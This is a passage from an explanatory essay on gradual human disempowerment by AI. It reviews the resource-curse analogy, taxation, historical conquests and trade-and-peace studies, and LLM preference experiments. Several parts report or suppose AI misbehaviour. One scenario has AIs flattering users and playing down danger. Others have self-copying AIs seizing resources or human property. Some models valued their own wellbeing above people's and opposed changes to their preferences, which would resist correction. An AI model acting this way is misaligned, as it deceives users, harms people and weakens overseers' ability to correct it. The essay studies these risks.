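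Researchers disagree about whether oil makes governments less accountable. The economist Kevin Tsui estimated in 2011 that discovering 100 billion barrels, about what Iraq started with, left a country's democracy score almost 20 percentage points below its earlier trend after thirty years, though very few countries have ever found that much oil. Simple comparisons between countries can also mislead, because a bad government may drive away every industry except oil, making the country look dependent on it. In 2011, Stephen Haber and Victor Menaldo instead compared countries with their own past over long periods. They found that growing reliance on resources didn't make countries more authoritarian, and in some tests it seemed to make them more democratic. Jørgen Andersen and Michael Ross replied in 2014 that oil began to obstruct democracy only after the 1970s, when governments took control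 of their oil from foreign companies and started to collect most of the profit.

If Andersen and Ross are right, the damage comes from money that goes straight to the government, which is also what Drago and Laine fear from AI. But oil seems to do more to keep autocrats in power than to bring down established democracies. A 2019 study by Masi and Ricciuti, which Drago and Laine cite, found that most states became less democratic after discovering oil, but those that were already quite democratic did not.

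Norway is the usual example of a country that avoided the resource curse. By Drago and Laine's figures, oil brings in about 30% of the Norwegian government's revenue, and mining brings in about a third in the Democratic Republic of the Congo. Yet Norway has saved more than $300,000 per person in its oil fund, while almost three-quarters of Congolese people lived on less than $2.15 a day in 2024. Before it found oil, Norway had a stable democracy, honest officials, working courts and a press that watched the government. *Resolving the automation paradox* (2026) also points to the fund, which plausibly lets most Norwegians benefit from the oil, and warns of political dangers wherever workers own little of a country's capital.

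Norway is weaker evidence about a world after superintelligence, because its government always needed its people. About 70% of its revenue came from sources other than oil, and Norwegians still ran the ministries and served in the army. Oman's rulers also needed human soldiers and had reason to fear a revolt. Drago and Laine think AI surveillance and cheap armed drones could remove that fear. They add that oil states have a reason to develop other industries because oil eventually runs out, while AI does not.

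In another respect, the comparison with oil may make AI look worse than it is. Oil earns large profits because only some countries have it. If many companies sell similar AIs, competition could push prices down, and much of the benefit would go to their users. Drago and Laine don't think the bad outcome is inevitable. They want stronger democratic institutions and technology that keeps people economically useful. Such technology could help for some years, but probably not once AIs greatly outperform people at nearly everything.

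### Whether all humans would lose power

*thoughts on gradual disempowerment*, a critical essay on the Alignment Forum, accepts that human wages would disappear but disputes that human income would disappear too. If people own the AIs and the AIs earn no wages, all income goes to people. If AIs did earn, say, 40% of all income, a 50% tax on it would still leave people with 80%. Rob Wiblin raised a similar objection in an interview with David Duvenaud, one of Kulveit's co-authors. Duvenaud said that trying to set up such protections was a great idea. The law would have to keep enforcing them, and people's share of new wealth could still shrink as Millidge describes.

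The author expects wealth and power to end up with a few people, such as the heads of the leading AI companies and the most powerful governments. The author finds it hard to see how these people would lose power too if their AIs were honest and did what they wanted, because there would be few enough of them to negotiate and their AIs could warn them before they lost control. The author guesses that a world where AIs do as they are told and every human still loses power is ten times less likely than extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe caused by misaligned AI.

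Defenders of the original argument reply that people at the top of an institution often serve it more than they control it. Officials still collect British taxes in the name of the King, who has almost no say in how the government spends them. An AI built to serve a ministry might similarly put the ministry's interests ahead of the minister's. But kings lost their power through open conflict. Parliament's side fought and executed Charles I, and James II fled after his opponents invited a foreign prince to invade. The example shows that a ruler can keep a title without power, but not that rulers fail to notice when they lose it.

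Whether the few who hold power are humans or AIs may matter little for most people's safety, because most people would have no influence either way. Human rulers would probably care more about other people than an AI with arbitrary goals would, and in a very rich economy they could easily support everyone else. But some human rulers have been cruel for reasons that an indifferent AI would not have.

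The critical essay also points out that handing decisions to AIs could be good for people, since human leaders are often selfish or incompetent. A patient who follows her doctor's advice gives up some decisions but stays in control as long as she can change doctors. Similarly, *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) counts people as permanently disempowered only if they have lost their influence and have no realistic way to get it back.

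The essay's author then tries to improve the argument he criticises. He imagines about 20 leading AI companies and hundreds of smaller ones that adapt their systems for customers. In this scenario, the AIs don't seek power, but they aren't quite honest. People prefer AIs that flatter them and play down the danger, and they come to think it fair for an AI to spend resources on its own pointless projects. Careful people refuse to join in and so own less of the economy each year. He finds this more convincing than he expected. He still doubts that AIs would stay only slightly misaligned for years, because millions of them could be working on the problem, each thinking a hundred times faster than a person.

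### What voters and users could do

People could try to make rules before they lose their influence. *How to Count AIs* (2026), which proposes a way to hold AI agents legally liable, says that humans will keep the power to vote, choose representatives and regulate AI. That describes the law accurately, but Kulveit and colleagues worry that the law will stop having much effect.

Voters would also need something to tax. Suppose an economy produces 100, of which 60 goes to wages taxed at 40% and 40 goes to capital taxed at 20%. The government collects 32. If AI doubles output to 200 while wages stay at 60, the government collects 52, but its share of output falls from 32% to 26%. If public services always use 30% of output, a surplus of 2 turns into a deficit of 8. *AI, Automation, and Fiscal Pressure* (2026) finds this pattern in a model of the European Union, where automation raises tax revenue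 without making public services easier to fund. The deficit in the example depends on spending growing with output. If services still cost 30, the government would have 22 left over. A government could also raise the tax on capital, so the loss of wages wouldn't by itself stop it from supporting people.

Raising tax revenue is harder if foreigners own the AI. *Simulating a Post-Automation Economy* (Wossnig, 2026) models a country that pays licence fees to AI owners abroad. Taxes on corporate profits, robots or computing largely miss those fees, and a wealth tax on residents can't reach the foreign owners. A tax collected where people use the AI does reach them. A country that owns its AI has the easier problem of dividing the profits among its people. So voters in a country that only imports AI could keep all their political rights and still have trouble paying for their pensions.

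*Position* urges governments to tax AI now, before they lose their reason to care about citizens. An early law would help create a fund and officials with an interest in protecting it. But a later government could repeal the law, so citizens would still need some power then.

Supporters of this approach can point out that institutions already look after many people who produce nothing. By one estimate, a well-paid American pays roughly a fifth of their income in taxes that go to older people, though few would send the money to a stranger by choice. This is good evidence that people can receive an income without being productive. But pensioners vote, many own property, and the officials and police officers who keep the system running have elderly parents. No existing welfare system shows what would happen to a population that nobody in power was related to or expected to join.

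Personal AIs might help people keep their influence. An AI that served only its user could read a thousand-page bill overnight and explain which clause would cut her pension. Kulveit and colleagues recommend developing such AI delegates, and Greenblatt favours them in *The best approaches for mitigating “the intelligence curse” (or gradual disempowerment)*.

Companies and governments would have AIs too, and could afford better ones. At present a clever person can sometimes outwit a large company, because the company also relies on human thinking. A cheap personal AI would probably lose a lawsuit against the best system a company could buy. A company's AIs could also work toward a single plan, while the AIs of a million citizens would have to reconcile what all their users wanted. Citizens' AIs might still be good enough to tell them when to vote against something, which would be valuable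 as long as votes affected what governments did.

Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects that Kulveit and colleagues describe a society sliding toward catastrophe with almost no opposition. People respond to what they expect as well as to what has already happened. A rumour that a bank is failing can cause it to fail by making customers withdraw their money. Similarly, the expectation of superintelligence could set off strikes, bans or political upheaval before superintelligence exists, a break Jedlička calls a "social singularity". This is a good reason to doubt that the decline would be smooth, but people could resist and still lose, and a strike would be most effective while companies still needed workers.

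### The argument that a smooth takeoff ends badly

*Nice-ish, smooth takeoff probably kills us in a few decades*, a forum essay, starts from much more hopeful assumptions. In its scenario, superintelligences are somewhat nice, and experiments on weaker AIs have taught people a lot about how to control them. Defensive systems stop any AI that tries to improve itself too quickly, and Earth is a protected zone under something like property law. However, nobody has fully solved alignment, and no single authority is in charge.

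The author guesses that most biological humans would still die, die out or have to give up their humanity within about 10 to 80 years. He says he is very uncertain, and considers both the hopeful assumptions and the 80-year figure very unrealistic. The guess covers several outcomes that people might judge differently. For example, someone who became software might count herself as dead if her neighbours had forced her to do it to keep up, but not necessarily if she had chosen it.

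In the essay, most of the damage comes from selection among AIs. Digital minds can copy and change themselves, and at least a few will want to spread as fast as possible. If one AI in a thousand belonged to a group that doubled every month, while the rest doubled every two months, that group would outnumber all the others after about 20 months. This growth can stay peaceful while the solar system has unused material. Once that runs out, the fastest-growing AIs can grow further only by taking what others have, and Earth is poorly defended. If AIs think a thousand times faster than people, their culture has the equivalent of a thousand years to change in every calendar year.

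The essay relies on Hanson's idea that we live in a "dream time". For most of history, populations grew until people had barely enough to live on. In recent centuries wealth has grown faster than population, so people have had enough to spare to be kind to outsiders. AIs that can copy themselves in minutes could use up such a surplus very quickly. The author also describes playing Factorio, a video game about building factories on an inhabited planet. He tried hard not to harm the native creatures but still wanted to destroy a small colony that was in his way.

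Several readers disagreed with parts of this. One noted that if people could defend a region of space against any attacker, they would lose the rest of the universe but stay alive. Another thought AIs might be aligned even though nobody had found a method that guaranteed it. A third compared planning for superintelligence to planning for the whole industrial age after seeing a steam engine in 1712, and feared that concentrating power to prevent one disaster would cause another. A fourth was more pessimistic than the author, and thought a few humans commanding obedient AIs could treat everyone else just as badly, even if the AIs did not evolve.

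The author agrees that superintelligences could prevent the outcome by acting together against the fastest spreaders, but only while those that cared about people were still dominant. The possibility of such action makes the argument less certain than its title suggests. In the numerical example, the fast group is only about 6% of the total after a year. Other AIs would have a selfish reason to stop it, since it threatens them too, and copies need chips and electricity that others could refuse to supply. They would be slower to act if every group was growing quickly and each hoped to win.

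### What connects the three losses

Each step from lost work to lost lives needs its own assumptions.

| Step | What has to be true | What could prevent it |
|---|---|---|
| From lost work to lost influence | Institutions respond mainly to people they need | Votes, courts and ownership keep working |
| From lost influence to lost income | Those in power can stop payments and gain by doing so | Secure property, or rulers who care slightly |
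| From lost income to lost lives | People can't afford necessities, grow them or get them as gifts | Cheap food, land of their own, or charity |
| From lost influence directly to lost lives | Those in power allow pollution or war that kills people | Rulers who need the same environment, or care about people |

Writers disagree most about the later steps. In his essay *The Risk of Gradual Disempowerment from AI*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz predicts that AIs would come to control the future and a growing share of its resources, and that humans would be unlikely to survive this for long. Greenblatt doubts that people's loss of economic value would kill huge numbers of them, for example by starvation.

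Their disagreement depends partly on how much it would take to support everyone. If the economy grew a thousandfold, supporting today's population at today's average standard of living would take 0.1% of output at current prices. Governments or owners who cared even slightly could provide that. But the supply of some necessities, such as farmland, can't grow a thousandfold, so their prices could rise much faster than other prices.

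*Abundance Is an Expenditure Condition* (2026) models when this happens. In a simplified version, every household earns 100 and spends half on manufactured goods and half on land. Automation then makes the goods much cheaper. If households spend only 10 on goods, they have 90 left for land. The amount of land is fixed, so its price rises by 80% and nobody gets more of it. If households respond to the low prices by spending 70 on goods, they have only 30 left for land, and its price falls. In the model, each person's access to a scarce good such as land depends partly on their purchasing power and partly on what they own. A family that owns a farm could therefore be safe while a family in the same economy that rents and lives on a fixed payment goes hungry.

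The outcome in the last row of the table could occur even if nobody became poor. People who had lost the power to stop a factory from poisoning a river might use a larger income to buy bottled water or move upstream, but the money wouldn't help if such factories were everywhere. A government could also keep paying generous pensions and start a war that killed the pensioners. Lost influence would lead to deaths on this scale only if the people or AIs in charge were badly mistaken, locked in competition, or nearly indifferent to what happened to everyone else.

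## What history shows about encounters between unequal parties

Writers on superintelligence often cite what past governments did when they were badly mistaken, locked in competition or nearly indifferent to the people in their power. Pessimists tend to mention colonial conquests that ended in mass death, but Assadi points out that many conquerors let the losers keep their land. The cases differ in how large the power gap was, whether the two sides shared a legal system, and whether the stronger side wanted the weaker side's labor or only its land. Four of them cover most of these differences.

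| Weaker side | Power gap | Shared legal system | What the stronger side wanted | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aboriginal Tasmanians, from 1803 | Very large | No | Pasture for sheep | Population fell by over 90%, and the survivors lost their land |
| Cherokee, 1830s | Large | Partly, through treaties and American courts | Farmland | Perhaps a fifth died, and most survivors had to move west |
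| Indian princes, 1858–1947 | Large | Partly, through treaties | Help with governing | Most kept their thrones and much of their income |
| Portugal's New Christians, 1497–1773 | Large, since they faced their own state | Yes | Their money, and religious conformity | Many prospered, while others lost their property, fled or died |

### Aboriginal Tasmanians

The British began to settle Van Diemen's Land, now Tasmania, in 1803. The island's people, the palawa, had lived there for at least 40,000 years and regularly burned the vegetation to keep grassland open for the animals they hunted. Byard and Maxwell-Stewart (2024) explain in *Estimating early contact-era populations for lutruwita (Tasmania)* that the burning also made the land ideal for settlers. The Crown took it and granted it to free colonists, who filled it with sheep, at first for meat and later for the London wool market. The colony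 was also a prison and received at least 73,500 convicts in its first fifty years, so landowners already had cheap labour and had little use for the palawa's work.

Nobody counted the palawa, the Aboriginal people of Tasmania, before the British came. Byard and Maxwell-Stewart work backwards from January 1831, when at least 311 were alive, allowing for disease, falling birth rates and the loss of land. Their three models put the original population between 3,848 and 12,106, a fall of 92–97% by 1831. *Genocide in Van Diemen's Land (Tasmania), 1803–1871* (Taylor, 2023) puts the population at about 6,000 in 1803, with just over 100 living in exile by 1835. Only 47 of the exiles were left by 1847, according to the University of Tasmania's *Telling Places in Country (TPIC)*.

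Historians disagree about how many palawa the colonists killed. Byard and Maxwell-Stewart use a figure of 800, which assumes four palawa deaths for each of about 200 Europeans killed. Ryan (2009), in *'The long shadow of remembrance'*, traces the dispute back to 1835. In 1995 Henry Reynolds put the number at 250 to 400, and in 2002 Keith Windschuttle claimed that the settlers had lost more people than the palawa. Ryan thinks later research leaves no doubt that massacres killed many hundreds. So That We Remember's *December Fourteen* calculates that even the 260 recorded killings, among roughly 1,000 people in the east of the island, amount to a yearly death rate 11 times the average for wars between non-state societies.

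Killing explains only part of the collapse. In Byard and Maxwell-Stewart's lowest model, war and the loss of land account for 1,356 deaths, so 800 killings would be 59% of them. In most wars, only about a quarter of the extra deaths come directly from fighting. Byard and Maxwell-Stewart take the higher share in their model as a sign that the original population was larger, and that hunger and illness killed more people than guns did. In their middle model, the killings are about 30% of these deaths. People who had lost the coast and their hunting grounds ate less, and cooking fires could reveal them to soldiers. Five outbreaks of lung disease killed an average of 27% of those exposed, even though they had European rations and medical care.

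A settler in Van Diemen's Land who only wanted grass for his sheep could help to destroy a people without wishing them dead, which resembles the side-effect harm that pessimists expect from an indifferent AI. But many colonists weren't indifferent. Clements (2013) finds in *Frontier Conflict in Van Diemen's Land* that much of the violence began with men seeking Aboriginal women, and that revenge and self-defence drove it later. The death rates are also a poor guide to what AIs would do, because some of the deaths came from diseases such as influenza, which AIs wouldn't carry.

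The colonial government showed some concern for the palawa. Taylor concludes that the British intentionally committed genocide but described it in the language of the humanitarian policies of the time. In late 1830 more than 2,200 soldiers, settlers and convicts swept the settled districts. Meanwhile George Augustus Robinson, who ran a mission, was trying to persuade the remaining palawa to surrender. Most eventually did, and the government moved them to a settlement on Flinders Island. Between 1832 and 1841 the settlement recorded 161 deaths and only seven births of children who survived their first year.

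Christiano argued that even slight concern would lead an AI to spare people if doing so took a billionth of its resources. To spare the palawa, the colony would have had to give up the pasture its economy depended on, and it offered them rations instead. Slight concern wasn't enough when the weaker side needed what the stronger side most wanted. The case is much weaker evidence about what happens when sparing people takes almost none of the stronger side's resources.

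Assadi calls Tasmania the most plausible case in which taking everything served the conquerors' interests. He thinks this was possible because the technological gap was enormous, the two sides had never shared a property system, and the palawa had no authorities to negotiate with. The last reason is doubtful. According to Byard and Maxwell-Stewart, many palawa spoke English by the 1820s, and Robinson did reach agreements with them. Grace thought ants could make a deal with us just by getting out of our way, if we could talk to them. The palawa could talk to the British and did get out of their way, but most of those who went to Flinders Island died there. Others survived elsewhere. Wikipedia's *Aboriginal Tasmanians* notes that writers long called the palawa extinct, although their descendants still have communities today.

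### The Cherokee

The Cherokee are a better test of the hope that people could protect themselves by sharing a legal and economic system with AIs before the power gap became too large. By the late 1820s the Cherokee had American-style farms, a newspaper, and a constitution modelled partly on the US one. American treaties recognised their land. Georgia tried to impose its laws on them, but the Supreme Court ruled in 1832 that it couldn't.

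None of this prevented the removal of the Cherokee. According to NEH, the federal humanities agency, the Senate ratified a removal treaty in 1836 by 31 votes to 15, one more than it needed, although the Cherokee Nation clearly didn't support it. In May 1838 the army began to round up 19,000 people. About 2,000 died in detention camps that summer, and another 2,000 to 3,000 died on the way west or soon after they arrived. The National Park Service's *What happened on the Trail of Tears* cites a missionary doctor's estimate of over 4,000 deaths, nearly a fifth of the population, but adds that nobody knows the true number. The survivors re-established their government in what is now Oklahoma. About 1,000 others escaped the roundup, and their descendants are the Eastern Band of Cherokee Indians.

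Economic ties didn't protect other tribes either. The U.S. government expelled about 80,000 Native Americans in all. According to Publishers Weekly's review of Claudio Saunt's history *Unworthy Republic*, they included communities closely connected to the economies around them. Saunt argues that the expulsion was avoidable and that Congress approved it by a very narrow margin.

Assadi doubts that Indian removal was in America's interest. Thomas Jefferson had wanted the tribes to take up modern farming, after which they would need perhaps a tenth of their land and could sell the rest under some pressure. Assadi thinks this was working for the Cherokee until Andrew Jackson abandoned it, and that abandoning it taught tribes further west that American promises were worthless and made later wars more costly. According to *'Unworthy Republic' Takes an Unflinching Look at Indian Removal in the 1830s*,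 a newspaper review of Saunt's book, the government budgeted $500,000 for all the removals and spent about $75 million, or more than $900 for each person expelled.

But a policy can hurt a country and still benefit the people who push it through. Southern slaveholders gained land for cotton, while taxpayers across the country shared the expense. Similarly, a few AIs might gain by seizing human property even if the loss of trust hurt AIs in general. Assadi's argument therefore holds only if the AIs that would lose from a seizure stop those that would gain.

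The AI researcher Daniel Filan raised a related problem in an interview, *Guive Assadi on AI Property Rights*. He thought the Cherokee case showed that property rights are hard to restore once broken, so one seizure could set off others. He imagined many AIs, each with perhaps a 0.5% chance of seizing something. With 100 AIs acting independently, the chance of at least one seizure would be 1 − 0.995¹⁰⁰, or about 39%. Assadi found this somewhat concerning, but suggested that AIs might police each other, as the United States should have policed the settlers who invaded Cherokee land. Filan replied that the United States would have had trouble policing its own president, Andrew Jackson.

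Enslaved people were in a different position because slaveholders wanted their labour. In 1869 the abolitionist Frederick Douglass said black Americans had avoided being killed off like the Indians only because they lived so close to white people. Slaveholders also had a financial reason to keep them alive. Their usefulness protected their lives to some extent, but it was also why they were enslaved.

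### Princes who kept their thrones

Assadi's most reassuring example is British India, where some royal houses that predated British rule kept their lands until 1948. When the British left in 1947, more than 500 princely states covered about two-fifths of the subcontinent's land and contained about a quarter of its people.

The British hadn't always been so restrained. Between 1848 and 1856 they annexed several states, in some cases because a ruler had died without a natural heir. This helped provoke the rebellion of 1857, and the next year the Crown promised to respect its treaties with the princes. It had practical reasons to keep that promise, since a small number of British officials governed hundreds of millions of people and relied on the princes to collect taxes, keep order and supply troops. Assadi gives a similar explanation for why the Spanish made the Aztec royal family into nobles.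 He also describes how the Mongols planned to kill the people of conquered China and turn the country into pasture, until an adviser, Yelü Chucai, persuaded them to tax it instead. All these conquerors needed local people to run or farm the places they had taken, but a superintelligence wouldn't.

The princes' fate after 1947 may therefore be more relevant. Hyderabad's ruler refused to join India, and the Indian army took his state in 1948. Most of the other princes joined peacefully, and the constitution of 1950 guaranteed them tax-free pensions called privy purses. India soon no longer needed the princes to govern anything, and its parliament abolished the pensions in 1971, 21 years after they were guaranteed.

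Many former princes kept their palaces and other private wealth after their privy purses were abolished. Only princes received privy purses, so abolishing them threatened nobody else, but the law that protected a prince's house also protected everyone else's. This fits Hanson's view that people are safest under a law that the powerful also use among themselves. A pension that AIs paid only to humans might be as easy to cancel as a privy purse.

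The British arrangement also benefited rulers much more than their subjects. If AIs copied it, they might look after a few politicians and company founders who helped them manage everyone else, then drop even these helpers once they no longer needed them.

### Merchants whom Portugal needed

In 1497 King Manuel I forced the Jews in Portugal to become Christians. People called these converts and their descendants New Christians for almost three centuries. They were the king's subjects and lived under the same law as other merchants, and they came to finance a large part of Portugal's overseas trade. They were still not safe, which suggests that economic value and a shared legal system are not enough to protect a minority.

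In 1506 a mob in Lisbon killed perhaps 2,000 New Christians, who were Jews forced to convert to Christianity and their descendants. The Inquisition, which Portugal established in 1536, imprisoned people it suspected of secretly practising Judaism and could confiscate their property. New Christian merchants used their wealth to buy protection. In 1605 they obtained a general pardon in return for 1.7 million cruzados, a huge sum, and in 1649 King João IV exempted them from confiscation so that they would invest in a company to protect trade with Brazil. After he died, the crown withdrew the exemption. Many New Christians moved to Amsterdam and other cities, taking their skills and connections to Portugal's competitors.

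In Thompson's model, a patient ruler takes little enough that productive people stay. Portugal's king often had reason to do this, but the Inquisition had religious motives and profited from confiscation, and some rival merchants were glad to see competitors ruined. The New Christians could bargain because they were useful, and many families stayed rich for generations, but they never got a promise that lasted. An indifferent AI wouldn't have the Inquisition's religious motives, but it could easily have the same interest in other people's property, especially if it could replace whatever those people contributed.

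### Whether trade keeps the peace

Salib and Goldstein suggest that trade may be why economically interdependent countries fight less than isolated ones. John Oneal and Bruce Russett tested the link between trade and conflict in a well-known 1997 study, comparing pairs of countries year by year from 1950 to 1985. They found that pairs had fewer military disputes when trade was more important to the less dependent country, even after allowing for democracy, alliances and relative power.

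In 1999 Katherine Barbieri and Gerald Schneider reviewed the theory and evidence on whether trade brings peace and found the link much less consistent. Results varied with the period and the measure of trade, and formal models didn't imply that trade always brings peace. Countries may also trade more because they already expect peace. Omar Keshk, Brian Pollins and Rafael Reuveny accounted for this in 2004 and found that conflict reduced trade, but trade no longer seemed to reduce conflict. Oneal, Russett and Håvard Hegre replied in 2010 that the effect returned with better controls for countries' size and the distance between them. The effect probably exists, but it's hard to measure and depends on the kind of trade.

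In a 2008 study, Philippe Martin, Thierry Mayer and Mathias Thoenig found that trade between two countries made war between them less likely, but that their trade with other countries made it more likely, because a country with many other trading partners loses less by fighting one of them. AIs that traded mostly with each other would similarly lose less by fighting people.

Salib and Goldstein also cite studies from India and Israel, which have clearer designs. Saumitra Jha (2013) compared South Asian towns that had been medieval trading ports with other towns in the region. The ports were five times less prone to Hindu-Muslim riots between 1850 and 1950, and about half as prone from 1950 to 1995. He tried to isolate the effect of trade, for example by comparing the ports with similar places on the coast. He argues that Muslims had connections across the Indian Ocean that Hindus couldn't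 easily copy or seize, so both sides gained by cooperating. Human workers wouldn't have this protection from an AI that could copy whatever they did.

Before Israel's 2015 election, Saumitra Jha and Moses Shayo gave randomly chosen Israelis Israeli or Palestinian financial assets and encouraged them to trade for up to seven weeks. This raised the share who voted for parties more favourable to the peace process by roughly five percentage points. Random assignment makes this good evidence that the assets changed votes. But the experiment concerns how people in one country weighed the risks of conflict over a few weeks, and it doesn't show whether a party that could win without much damage would hold back.

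Most of these studies concern states or communities that could seriously hurt each other. The Cherokee and the New Christians also traded with the people who expelled or robbed them, but the studies of disputes between states leave out cases like theirs.

### What weak concern does for animals

The power gap between people and other animals is larger than any gap between human societies, and people care about animals to some extent. In 2024 the UN Environment Programme counted 17.6% of the world's land and inland waters, and 8.4% of the ocean, as protected or conserved areas. A 2020 report from the Paulson Institute and its partners estimated that the world spent $124–143 billion a year protecting nature, or about 0.15% of economic output. That share is more than a billion times the trillionth of resources that Christiano thought might be enough to spare humanity. Some of this money goes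 to protecting water supplies and tourism, but part of it also protects animals of no practical use to anyone.

People also kill more than 80 billion land animals for food every year. Most are chickens, and most live on factory farms. Many people who say they dislike these conditions still buy the meat because it's cheap and they like it. This shows that people can act against a sincere preference for the sake of a fairly small convenience. It isn't a direct forecast, since a superintelligence would have no obvious reason to farm people, but an AI that cared about people could still harm them if it cared slightly more about finishing its factories on time.

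Even conservation often does little for individual animals. In 2018 Yinon Bar-On, Rob Phillips and Ron Milo estimated that livestock made up about 60% of the weight of all mammals, people 36% and wild mammals only 4%. A government can save a species by protecting a few thousand animals while farms replace most of its former range. If AIs preserved humanity in the same way, they might keep only a small population on a reserve. Horses did better than most animals after losing their work because people enjoyed keeping them, but far fewer were left.

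### How far the comparisons reach

People arguing about AI chose most of these cases to support a conclusion. Nobody has taken a random sample of encounters between strong and weak societies and counted how often the weak kept their property. Even such a count would depend on definitions. British India looks like a success for property rights if one considers only the princes, but much less so if one includes all their subjects. So the fact that two of the four groups here lost nearly all their land doesn't mean humans would have a 50% chance of losing theirs.

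The cases can still refute general claims. Tasmania and the Cherokee removal show that being able to talk, trade or go to court doesn't guarantee safety, and India shows that a stronger power doesn't always take everything it could. The conquerors in these cases spared people more often when they needed the people themselves than when they needed only the land, so it may matter whether the stronger party needs the weaker one. This pattern makes economic sense, but four cases chosen for their differences can't establish how strong it is.

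The conquerors were also human. They could feel sympathy, and they had relatives and colleagues who might object to a massacre, but they could also hate. Assadi thinks many of history's worst seizures came from racism or ideology and did not serve the interests of the people who carried them out, so an AI that only wanted paperclips might have less reason to commit them. Filan suggested in their interview that training AIs on human values might increase the danger, because an AI that thinks about people a great deal is more likely to hate them than one with random goals. Assadi found this plausible but didn't believe it, mainly because he thinks efforts to align AIs are working and sees no reason why they would soon fail.

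His main answer to the alarming cases is that AIs and people will start with a smaller gap and share a property system for a long time before it becomes enormous. That differs from what happened in Tasmania, but the Cherokee had dealt with the United States through treaties for about fifty years before their removal, and the New Christians had belonged to Portuguese society for much longer when the crown broke its promises. A shared system may give the weaker side time and allies, but people would still need those allies after AIs no longer needed them.

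The power gap between people and superintelligences might be larger than any in the past. Conquerors had limited reach, so some of their victims could hide in the mountains, live on islands that settlers didn't want, or move to another country. AIs that used the whole planet might leave nowhere to go. On the other hand, every conqueror in these cases had far fewer resources than a civilisation that could use most of the Sun's light. Tasmania's settlers would have had to give up their best pasture to leave the palawa their hunting grounds, whereas such a civilisation could spare humanity by giving up a billionth of what it owned.

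## What tests and incidents with today's AI systems show

None of the historical cases involved an AI. Today's AI systems are much weaker than a superintelligence and still depend on people for computers and electricity. But researchers can ask them what they prefer, watch what they choose and read the reasoning they write down. This gives some evidence on whether AIs would consider people's interests at all, restrain one another or act together, keep to rules, and deal fairly with weaker parties.

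### What models prefer when researchers ask

In *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) made 23 language models choose between pairs of outcomes from a list of 500. The outcomes included the model receiving a pet parrot and AIs gaining the legal right to own property. The researchers presented each pair in both orders, because the order can affect the answer.

They then looked for a score for each outcome that would explain the choices. In their model, the value of an outcome varies around an average μ with variance σ², and the chance of choosing outcome x over outcome y is

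Φ[(μₓ − μᵧ) / √(σₓ² + σᵧ²)]

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. If x averages one point higher than y and both variances are 0.5, the AI chooses x about 84% of the time. No set of scores would work well for an AI that chose at random, or that preferred A to B, B to C and C to A. The scores fitted larger models better than smaller ones, and in the largest models circles of that kind turned up less than 1% of the time.

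To compare lives, Mazeika and colleagues fitted a curve to the value of saving N people from a given group:

U(N) = a ln N + b

If two groups have the same a, saving N₁ people from the first is worth as much as saving N₂ from the second when N₁/N₂ = e^((b₂ − b₁)/a). OpenAI's GPT-4o valued one Japanese life about as much as ten American lives. It also valued its own wellbeing above a middle-class American's, and the wellbeing of some other AIs above that of some people.

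These values are bad, but an AI that held them would not be indifferent to people. Even at ten to one, each American life counts for something, and the argument that an AI could spare people at little sacrifice requires only slight concern. The shape of the curve is more worrying. If saving one person counts as zero, saving eight billion is worth 22.8a and saving eight million is worth 15.9a, so an AI with this curve could let 999 of every 1,000 people die and still keep about 70% of the value it placed on humanity. Nobody has shown that the curve holds for such large numbers, though.

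The main weakness of the study is that a model gives up nothing by choosing one sentence over another. *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* (2026) repeats the exercise with seven newer models, including DeepSeek-V3.2 and GPT-5.4-mini, on outcomes about religion, animals, countries and policy. The fitted scores correctly predicted an average of 94.4% of the choices that the researchers had set aside for checking, so the consistent rankings aren't peculiar to older models. But the researchers also compared the rankings with the models' behaviour and reported a gap between them. An AI may therefore not act on its rankings, whether that would mean favouring itself over an American or giving something up to protect human life.

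*Incoherent Values?* (2026) also questions whether models' preferences respond sensibly when an outcome becomes more or less intense. The paper takes outcomes from Mazeika's list and presents several versions of each, from mild to extreme. A model could have no circular preferences and still fail this test, for example by caring more about a small oil spill than a large one.

In Mazeika's results, larger models were generally more opposed to gaining power by coercion, although a few capable ones still favoured it. Larger models were also more opposed to future changes in their own preferences, though the researchers point out that this doesn't show models actively resisting such changes. If opposition to preference changes kept growing with model size, it would be reassuring in an AI with good values, but it would make an AI with slightly wrong values harder to correct.

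Other researchers have asked models directly about people and machines. In *BiasLab* (2026), ten models judged the claim that AI-assisted hiring finds better candidates than human-only hiring, as well as the opposite claim. All ten leaned towards AI-assisted hiring, by 0.38 to 0.99 standard deviations. This is weak evidence that they prefer AIs to people, because AI-assisted hiring still involves a person and may work better. *Language Models Exhibit Inconsistent Biases Towards Algorithmic Agents and Human Experts* (2026) compares what models say about human experts and algorithms with which of the two they rely on after seeing how well each performs, and finds that their biases are inconsistent.

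### AIs as customers and employers

AIs' more ordinary choices affect people who sell to them or apply to them for work. In *AI-AI Bias*, Laurito, Davis and colleagues (2024) borrowed a method economists use to detect discrimination, in which employers receive identical applications under different names. They gave a model two descriptions of the same product, one written by a person and one by a language model, and asked which to buy. They also asked models to choose between scientific papers based on their abstracts. Jan Kulveit, one of the researchers, later co-wrote *Gradual Disempowerment*.

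The journal PNAS published an expanded version in 2025, in which five models both wrote the descriptions and chose between them. *A Shared Taste for Model-Written Text* (Żatuchin, 2026) recalculated its results from 21,828 valid choices. The five models chose GPT-4's product descriptions over the human ones between 77% and 95% of the time, compared with 36% for human judges.

In the 2024 version, the human judges were research assistants, and the samples were small. The judges also preferred GPT-4's abstracts to human-written ones 60% of the time, which may mean that GPT-4 writes better abstracts. Laurito and colleagues therefore considered the result for papers inconclusive.

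Many models also favour the text in one position, either first or second, which can make a strong preference for AI writing look mild. Suppose a model picks the first text in 80% of cases regardless of content, and picks the AI's text in 90% of the rest. Since each pair appears in both orders, the model picks the AI's text 0.8 × 50% + 0.2 × 90% = 58% of the time.

Żatuchin also tested whether each model favours its own writing. Across all three kinds of text, the models favoured their own by 1.9 percentage points, too little to distinguish from zero. The test would have had a 97% chance of detecting a five-point preference. The five models seem to favour AI writing in general, which weakens the hope that a person whose offer one AI rejects could get a different judgement from a rival AI.

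The bias is against human writing, though, so people can avoid it by having an AI write for them. Laurito and colleagues call this a kind of tax on taking part in the market. They also raise the possibility that AIs could keep the best writing systems to themselves, which would be worse.

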